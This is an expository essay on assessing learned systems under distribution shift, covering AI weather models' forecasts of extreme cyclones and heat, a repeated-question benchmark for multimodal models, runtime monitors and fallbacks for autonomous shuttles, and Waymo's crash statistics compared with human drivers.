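Suppose a town trains a pedestrian detector on 50,000 summer images. It misses 0.5% of the people in new summer images and 4% of those in images from December evenings. Part of the increase may come from the darkness, which makes people harder to spot whatever the training data. To separate the two effects, the town trains a second detector on 50,000 images from both seasons, which misses 2.5% of the people in the December images. Of the extra 3.5 percentage points, about 2 come from the harder conditions and about 1.5 from the lack of winter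 images in training. The two training sets have to be the same size because more data might have helped by itself.

Researchers usually compare calibration as well as accuracy. A detector trained on summer images might give each of a set of December images a 90% probability of containing a person when only 70% of them do. Researchers also often report worst-group performance, the score for the group of cases the model handles worst. An overall error rate of 4% might combine 3% for adults with 12% for children.

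### Earlier benchmarks

The 2021 WILDS benchmark collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, where the test data differ from the training data because, for example, tissue slides come from a new hospital or satellite images from later years. On the satellite images, a standard model classified about 53% correctly overall but only about 32% in the region where it did worst. Training methods designed to handle shifts mostly failed to close such gaps.

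In the same year, Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers on original and shifted data. Models that did better on the original data usually did better on the shifted data too, and the relationship was nearly linear. There were exceptions, so developers cannot always choose the most robust model by its ordinary accuracy. Calibration was less dependable, as Ovadia and colleagues had found in 2019. It worsened as the shift grew stronger, even for models that were well calibrated on the original data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best.

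### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then tested it on the strongest ones. They wanted to see whether it could learn from weaker storms how a stronger one develops. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

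FourCastNet takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. The model was trained on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A storm's strength was measured by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as a cyclone gets stronger. Storms that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours counted as Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

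The researchers prepared five training sets and trained five copies of the model on each, starting from different random weights:

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, with every strong cyclone kept | About the same |
| All data with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics, also 25% | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
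| Data with such cyclones in the western Pacific | Weaker than with full data, but many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| Data with such cyclones in the North Atlantic | Weaker than with full data, but many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The second row is the control. It rules out the smaller amount of data as the reason for the failure in the third.

The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each training set, five copies of the model ran from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, giving 5,100 forecasts from an early stage of the storms and another 5,100 from a later one. The winds of one storm, Hurricane Lee in 2023, rose by 85 mph in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on data that included strong cyclones showed Lee reaching Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee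 weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Emergency planners using those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before a storm passed 988 hPa, the cut-off for removal from the training data, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening on the first day, which then slowed sharply near that value. When a forecast began after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

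### What transferred between oceans

The models trained without strong storms in one ocean basin did much better. They predicted strengthening for every storm tested in that basin, whether the forecast started early or late. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the model trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the model trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because latitude and terrain are implicit in the inputs, so the model could have learned to associate strong storms with particular places.

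The training set with no strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms draw their energy from a different process, and their winds depend much less on their central pressure, so they didn't help the model with tropical storms. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a storm resembles those in the training data by comparing one variable with its range in that data.

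The Dubai rainfall of April 2024 is a natural example of the same transfer. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. Because that data covered the whole globe, the models may have learned from similar events elsewhere, which *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls translocation.

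### Why the average looked the same

The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on the usual scores for global and tropical weather. They also matched the others on Category 1–2 storms and on the paths of strong cyclones. Those paths depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

Storms cover too little area to affect a global average much. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error is the same everywhere and then doubles at those points, its global mean squared error rises by 0.5%, and its root mean squared error, which forecasters usually report, rises by about 0.25%. Miller and colleagues' straight line also doesn't predict performance on the shifted cases, where models with nearly equal ordinary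 accuracy performed very differently.

In a real cyclone, pressure and wind nearly balance each other away from the ground, but in the models' forecasts they were out of balance within about 200 km of the centre. The imbalance was just as bad in the models trained on the full data, which still predicted strong storms, so the missing training examples are a better explanation for the other models' failure than the missing physics.

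The experiment used one fairly old model, which the researchers chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect the result to apply to other AI weather models, which learn in much the same way, but they did not test any of them.

### Replies from newer weather models

Two studies of unmodified models seemed to support that expectation. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that FourCastNet and another model, Pangu, underpredicted temperatures almost only on the hottest occasions. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's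 *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave as if they had an "implicit ceiling".

Critics replied in October 2026 that even a perfect model could have produced this pattern. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, and their training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. A model that predicts the average would forecast 38°C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41.1°C, so the forecast is about 3.1°C too low. On the 2% of days above 42°C, it is about 4.8°C too low. The error grows with the margin because the researcher selected the hottest days after the temperatures were known.

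A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles were also well calibrated. Records occurred about as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but nearly 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted. The loss of calibration that Ovadia and colleagues observed is therefore not inevitable. A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records above every physics-based forecast to between 9% and 16%, though the AI ensembles still had better overall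 scores for extremes.

Which temperatures count as records depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 local heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. All the miss rates were much higher against measurements from weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 and the other AI ensemble still missed fewer records (50% to 52%) than the physics-based ensemble (62% to 63%).

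*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles at increasing distances beyond the old records. The AI models nearly always beat the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold, but the results for wind were mixed. A better score for extremes can come largely from fewer false alarms. For heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61% better than the physics-based ones across all cases, but 18% worse on the cases where such heat occurred. There were only 28 of those cases, many probably from the same heatwaves, and scoring only the events that happened favours a system that predicts extremes too often. A city that needs warning of extreme heat would still want to see both figures.

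Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 (FGN in their paper) forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated their speed in the first days of the forecast, and its ensembles had calibration errors.

These replies weaken the claim that AI models can't forecast beyond a local record, but they don't repeat the cyclone experiment, because nobody removed strong events from the newer models' training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they recommend more removal experiments. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) also leaves open whether such models can produce events more extreme than any they trained on.

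### Asking the same thing sixteen times

People outside the companies that build large language models rarely know exactly what is in the training data, so they can't remove anything from it or be sure that a test question is new to the model. But they can change a question slightly and check whether the answer is still right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues did this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

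The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on every question six times. They then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter test.

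| Model | Single try | Four out of four on one question | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Some drop is unavoidable when one error fails the whole family, so the size of the drop matters more than whether there is one. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in about 2% of the questions, which it gets wrong on practically every try. Asking it again and taking the majority answer would therefore correct almost nothing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from answers that varied between tries.

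Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. That question had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three had 11 in total. An engineer who uses one company's model to check another's therefore can't assume that their errors are independent.

Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, and longer reasoning helped little with those. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-in-a-row score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be easiest for models, so a human assessor's sense of what is too simple to need testing is a poor guide.

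People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try without tools. Nobody tested them on repeats and variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

The benchmark covers single questions, but many companies now use models as agents that carry out long tasks. Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency between runs and robustness to small changes have improved more slowly than their accuracy.

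### From a test score to a failure rate

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had got it wrong, so the best models' error rate of about 3% on a single try applies to questions selected for difficulty. If such questions make up 1 in 100 of what users ask, and the model answers everything else correctly, its overall error rate is about 3 in 10,000. If they make up 1 in 10,000, the rate is about 3 in a million. An assessor can't determine from the benchmark which figure is closer, because the share of difficult questions depends on the operational profile, the mix of questions users ask, and the experimenters chose their own mix.

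For cyclones, part of the profile can be estimated from the length of the training record. FourCastNet's covers 37 years, so in a stable climate the chance that next year's strongest storm will exceed all those in the record is 1 in 38. The climate isn't stable, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that hot records on land now fall several times more often than they otherwise would. But combining this kind of figure with the experiment's results would be misleading. The models were trained on storms no stronger than Category 2 and tested on Category 5, while a storm that breaks a 37-year record may do so only narrowly. The experiment doesn't measure how well a model handles storms slightly stronger than those in its training data.

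The number of test cases also limits the conclusions. If a new model forecast all 20 storms well, the calculation behind the 3/*p* rule would show, with 95% classical confidence, only that the model fails on fewer than 14% of such storms.

The results are more useful when an operator can measure how often the changed condition occurs. The town could then weight the summer detector's 4% miss rate by the share of encounters on December evenings, as with the rainy nights earlier, if the test images are a fair sample of those evenings. The calculation covers only the shift the town thought to test. It would not include an increase in the miss rate caused by a road surface that reflects headlights differently or a dark school uniform.

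An experiment can refute a claim without an operational profile. The cyclone experiment shows that a low average error does not establish that a forecasting model is safe to use for the strongest storms. A forecasting service that claims its model is safe for those storms would need evidence from strong storms. It would also need a way to detect unfamiliar ones as they develop, since nothing in the forecasts for Hurricane Lee indicated a problem.

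## Runtime monitors and fallbacks

A forecaster can set aside a doubtful forecast, but a moving shuttle has to act within the next second. Engineers therefore pair a runtime monitor with a fallback. If the monitor catches the learned component's dangerous outputs in time and the fallback keeps everyone safe, engineers don't have to prove that the component is always right.

### A simple system guarding a complex one

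The usual design is called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system. A simpler, verified controller stands by, and a decision module gives it control when the system nears the edge of its safe region. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover, so the shuttle must switch while it still has room to stop before an obstacle. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. *GURU* (2026) applies the same design to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm as the verified tier.

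Aviation has a standard for this design, which the standards body ASTM International first published for drones in 2017, building on NASA flight research. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. Under it, a safety monitor checks the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the monitor detects a malfunction or an approach to an unsafe state, it must disengage the function and start a recovery function. Manufacturers can then use software whose source code they can't obtain, and update it after certification with little new approval work.

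According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Every operating point also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, developers have to supply it or prohibit operation. If the shuttle's fallback is to brake to a stop, and the brakes can't hold it on an icy hill, the town has to keep the shuttle off icy hills.

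Suppose the shuttle's learned driving software would kill someone once in 100 hours without intervention. To meet a limit of one death in 10⁸ hours, the monitor and fallback together may fail in at most one of a million such situations. If the software would kill someone only once in 10,000 hours, they may fail in one of 10,000. Under the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating this lower reliability takes 30,000 failure-free tests instead of 3 million.

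A monitor can be given an easier target by counting the learned software's own record, but the monitor must then be tested in situations like those in which that software fails. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the failure rates of two systems as if their failures were independent, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret and no feasible amount of testing can establish independence.

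### When the monitor has to recognize people

Some monitors need no machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can check its position, and conventional guidance can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task to suit the monitor, for instance by giving a shuttle bus an isolated track.

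On an open street, the monitor needs data on where people are. If that data comes from learned perception, the monitor has the same weakness as a proof about the planning software, because even a faultless check cannot protect a pedestrian the detector has missed.

A monitor can have its own sensors and cruder perception than the main system, as automatic emergency braking does in ordinary cars. But collisions ahead are only one danger, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Crude perception also causes false alarms. If the main system correctly identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the monitor may register an unknown obstruction and brake hard.

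Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, test a way to reduce such needless stops. Their monitor uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a geometric method without machine learning. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its settings. As an invented example, let *k* be 0.01 and *b* be 0.1 metres. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 12.4 metres to stop. At that distance, the guarantee covers objects at least 22 cm high, which might just include a person lying in the road. A slower shuttle needs less distance, so the guarantee covers lower objects.

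The plain version of the monitor brakes for any obstacle in its field of view. A second version takes the position of the lane from the learned system and only releases the throttle if the obstacle is in the next lane. The researchers simulated missed detections by recording the learned system's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

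| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Hit it in every run | Finished all 10 routes |
| Plain monitor | Stopped in every run | Finished 1 |
| Lane-aware monitor | Stopped in every run | Finished 7 |

Ten runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 26%, with 95% classical confidence. The safety claim rests mainly on the geometric guarantee and a proof about the architecture, both of which assume stationary obstacles and working sensors.

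The proof lets the monitor use a learned output only if that output and the monitored function don't depend on each other. Lane detection qualifies because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. But both can still fail together, because one learned model produced both outputs from the same sensors, and fog or low sun could affect both. Bansal and colleagues show that if both are wrong, the lane-aware monitor can be less safe than the plain one, although still no worse than having no monitor. They exclude this case from the guarantee, arguing that a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger.

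### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation, or the disagreement among several separately trained networks.

Researchers often compare these detectors at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which means a false alarm on the other 5%. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 from the shuttle's camera is unfamiliar and that the detector catches 95% of those. The share of alarms that are true is

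$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.9999}\approx0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. At ten frames a second, the camera takes 36,000 frames an hour. Only 3.6 of them are unfamiliar, and the detector catches about 3.4, but it also raises about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 10,500.

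Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames before the shuttle reacts. If errors on different frames were independent, the results would be:

| Frames needed for an alarm | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching an unfamiliar object visible for five frames | Shortest delay after the first frame | Distance travelled at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1,800 | Over 99.99% | None | 0 m |
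| Three of the last five | About 42 | 99.9% | 0.2 s | 1.7 m |
| Five in a row | About 0.01 | 77% | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |

Real errors are not independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A strange shadow that triggers false alarms for two seconds affects 20 frames in a row. If all 1,800 false alarms came in bursts of that length, there would be 90 bursts an hour, and the five-in-a-row rule would remove none of them. The same rule would always miss a child who is visible for only three frames between parked vans. An assessor therefore needs false-alarm and detection rates measured on continuous driving, which can't be calculated from results on separate images.

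A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs may raise a needless alarm at a pedestrian in carnival costume, even if the pedestrian detector finds her easily. It can also miss errors in familiar scenes. Suppose the network misreads one in ten unfamiliar frames and 6 in 100,000 familiar ones, but familiar frames are so much more common that in an hour it makes about 0.4 errors on unfamiliar frames and 2.2 on familiar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss about six in seven of these errors. Recognizing a danger doesn't ensure a safe response either, since a car can detect a flooded road and still drive into it.

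Hodge and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution detection" broadly, to include checks for model uncertainty and unsafe outputs. For the shuttle, an assessor would want to know what share of unusual images each check catches and what share of dangerous errors it catches in time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a model's output and guarantees how often that margin will contain the true value. Suppose the town checks the shuttle's distance estimates for 999 pedestrians against the true distances. It sorts the errors by size and finds that the 950th smallest is 1.2 metres. For the next pedestrian, the shuttle reports its estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres.

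In general, let there be *n* such calibration cases and let *α* be the permitted miss rate. If *q* is the error at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up, then for a new case with true value *Y* and estimate *Ŷ*,

$$\Pr\bigl(|Y-\hat Y|\le q\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, unlike the margins for power lines, which assumed a normal distribution. It does assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950.

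The 95% is an average over all conditions. If rainy nights supply 5% of the cases, the margin could contain the truth for only 57% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 97% in other conditions. The town could calibrate rainy nights separately, but strict guarantees require a lot of data. For a miss rate of *α*, a finite margin requires at least 1/*α* − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for 5% and 999,999 for one in a million.

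Engineers can use the same method to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector. With scores from 9,999 familiar images, they can limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 if later familiar images are exchangeable with these. This limit gives no information about how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch.

Exchangeability fails when conditions drift, such as when the shuttle calibrated in summer drives in December. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the miss rate used for the next margin after every prediction:

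$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where err*ₜ* is 1 if the last margin missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers *αₜ*, which widens the next margin. Whatever the data, the average miss rate stays close to the target in the long run. With a target of 5%, a starting value of 5% and *γ* = 0.005, it lies between about 3.1% and 6.9% over 10,000 predictions.

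A good long-run average can include a short dangerous period. From that starting value, eleven margins in a row could miss before *αₜ* falls below zero and the margin becomes infinite. At ten predictions a second, the shuttle would travel about 9 metres in that time. An infinite margin gives the planner no information about where the pedestrian is, so the shuttle would have to treat it as an alarm. The method also needs the true distance soon after each prediction, which a shuttle in service may be unable to measure.

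Zheng and colleagues think conformal bounds could be useful at the boundary between learned perception and the rest of the system. For the shuttle, such a bound could limit how often the reported distances are too far from the true ones, which would provide part of the statistical evidence needed for a proof about braking.

### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers can also monitor whether a proof's assumptions still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and steers round obstacles. They had verified a model of the vehicle under assumptions that included these six:

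- **A1:** The vehicle is in one of the starting states that the proof covers.
- **A2:** It moves as the model of its dynamics predicts.
- **A3:** The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a limit.
- **A4:** The errors in the distance and direction to the pipeline stay within limits.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacle.
- **A6:** The detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

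Requiring all six at every moment would cause needless alarms. When the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 don't matter, because there is no reported obstacle whose distance or existence could be wrong. When it reports one, A5 doesn't matter. The proof therefore applies if

$$(\text{no obstacle reported}\wedge A1\wedge A2\wedge A4\wedge A5)\;\vee\;(\text{obstacle reported}\wedge A1\wedge A2\wedge A3\wedge A4\wedge A6).$$

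If each assumption has a 1% chance of being false, the probability that all six hold is at least 94%, regardless of how they depend on one another. When no obstacle is reported, only four of them matter, and this lower bound rises to 96%.

That figure is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption can be harmless. For example, a strong current may push the vehicle off its predicted path in open water, where there is nothing to hit. The individual probabilities are hard to estimate. The vehicle can't observe its true distance from an obstacle, so the monitor has to infer it from the same sonar that may be at fault. Murky water could also break A3, A5 and A6 together. Ruchkin and colleagues proposed separate confidence monitors for each component and a method for combining them, but their position paper reports no test results.

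### Estimating risk by situation

A monitor can combine the neural network's uncertainty with information about outside conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (July 2025) did this for a self-parking car's object detector in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They started with a hazard, a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and traced its causes to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. They then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that shows how the factors affect one another.

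The diagram also includes the coverage of the training data, the test results and an estimate of the detector's uncertainty. The software estimates this uncertainty by running the detector repeatedly with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. During a drive, current readings of the weather, road and speed update the probability that the detector is working correctly.

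Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator with changing weather, but gave no figures for accuracy or false alarms. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation results can refine the limits of the operating envelope. The refined limits need checking because, in one example with certain light and fog, they exclude speeds above about 44 km/h but allow some above 57 km/h.

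Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, estimate the performance of a component separately in each situation, such as rain at night. If *r* is the number of successes and *s* the number of failures, the estimated success rate and the remaining uncertainty are

$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With no evidence, *E* is 50% and *u* is 100%. If the vehicle's situation is uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a failure with an 80% chance of having happened in rain adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

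In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates settled near the true values after 5,000 trials. The researchers then applied the method to a detector on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
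| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The combined figure doesn't show the result for fog at dawn or dusk. That result comes from only 22 people, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the share the detector found runs from about 8% to 45%. The interval could be wider if several of those people appeared in the same picture. Even so, the town would have good reason to keep a shuttle with this detector off the road in such fog until it had more evidence.

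Herd and colleagues also found that when the vehicle misidentifies the situation, the estimates become less distinct, but the order of risk doesn't change at realistic error rates. For rare situations, the effect can still be large. If 1% of the clear-day cases were wrongly counted as fog at dawn or dusk, they would add 42 cases to the original 22. By the formulas above, the estimated share found would double to 51% and the uncertainty would fall from 8.3% to 3%, making the estimate more favourable and apparently more certain.

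All these results come from labelled images, where researchers know whom the detector missed. A vehicle in service would need another source for that information, such as people reviewing its recordings. The method also gives old evidence the same weight as new, so it would respond slowly to a failing camera. It can't account for situations that nobody has listed, and like ordinary recall, it counts all missed people equally. It is better suited to deciding when and where the shuttle may run than to triggering the brakes.

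### Time to react and places to stop

A correct alarm can come too late. Suppose someone steps out 13 metres ahead of the shuttle in clothing that the pedestrian detector doesn't recognize, and only the out-of-distribution alarm can trigger the brakes. If the shuttle reacts to the first frame, it stops in 12.4 metres. Under the five-in-a-row rule, it needs 15.7 metres and hits the person at about 15 km/h. Braking twice as hard would stop it in 10 metres, but could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

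ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, but people need time to understand what is happening. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when they weren't under time pressure. A shuttle at 30 km/h covers 17 metres in 2 seconds and more than 200 in 26. A remote operator could help a stopped shuttle get moving again, but could not reliably prevent a collision seconds away. With more than 500 false alarms for every true one, the operator would also have good reason to stop taking alarms seriously.

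Stopping in a live traffic lane is itself a hazard because other vehicles may hit the shuttle from behind or swerve around it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in a million unnecessary stops leads to a death. One unnecessary stop an hour would then cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the EU's indicative limit for all causes. To keep these deaths to a tenth of that limit, the shuttle could make only one unnecessary stop every 100 hours.

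A fallback with several stages can make each alarm less disruptive. Nuclear plants use a limitation system designed to keep the reactor running within safe bounds, and a separate shutdown system that acts if this fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, in which a second learned system acts early and cautiously so that the assured emergency brake is rarely needed. The main planner also has to allow for the brake's behaviour, and may need to avoid a safe manoeuvre that would set it off.

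The shuttle could first respond to a doubtful frame by slowing from 30 to 20 km/h. This would shorten its stopping distance from 12.4 to 5.7 metres, and a false alarm would usually delay the passengers by only a few seconds.

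## Crash records, recalls and investigations of driverless cars

Driverless cars, unlike the town's invented shuttles, already carry passengers in American cities. Companies count the cars' crashes and compare them with those of human drivers, while regulators and crash investigators keep files on particular failures. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has a long history in both kinds of record. Its cars crash far less often than human drivers, but they have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through freeway roadworks.

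### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places:

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
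| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the standard formula for counts of rare events and treat the human figures as exact. Waymo's method also accounts for random variation in the human crash record, but that record covers billions of miles, so this makes little difference.

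Chance can't explain reductions this large. An error in the human benchmark could, but the benchmark would need to be almost five times too high before chance could account for the gap in injury crashes, and more than six times too high for serious injuries.

The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published counts don't show which vehicle ran into which. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, a difference that could be due to chance.

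Koopman and Widen's warning about shifting risk from one group to another applies to totals like these. There is no sign of a shift among the groups that Waymo counts separately. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But Waymo does not count children getting off a school bus as a separate group.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash reports and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. The figures above are therefore not evidence about freeway driving.

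It then adjusts for location, since robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts where people crash more often. If *h(a)* is the human crash rate in area *a*, and *w(a)* is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

$$b=\sum_a w(a)\,h(a).$$

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their city average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the human benchmark for that mix of miles is 5. A fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than the city average but better than people driving where it drives. This weighting matters a great deal because the adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

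The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but human drivers often don't call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which implies that the true number is 47% higher than the reported number (1/0.68 = 1.47). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes in its comparisons of serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

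A comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates also has to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human record has to count vehicles too. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make any robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad by comparison.

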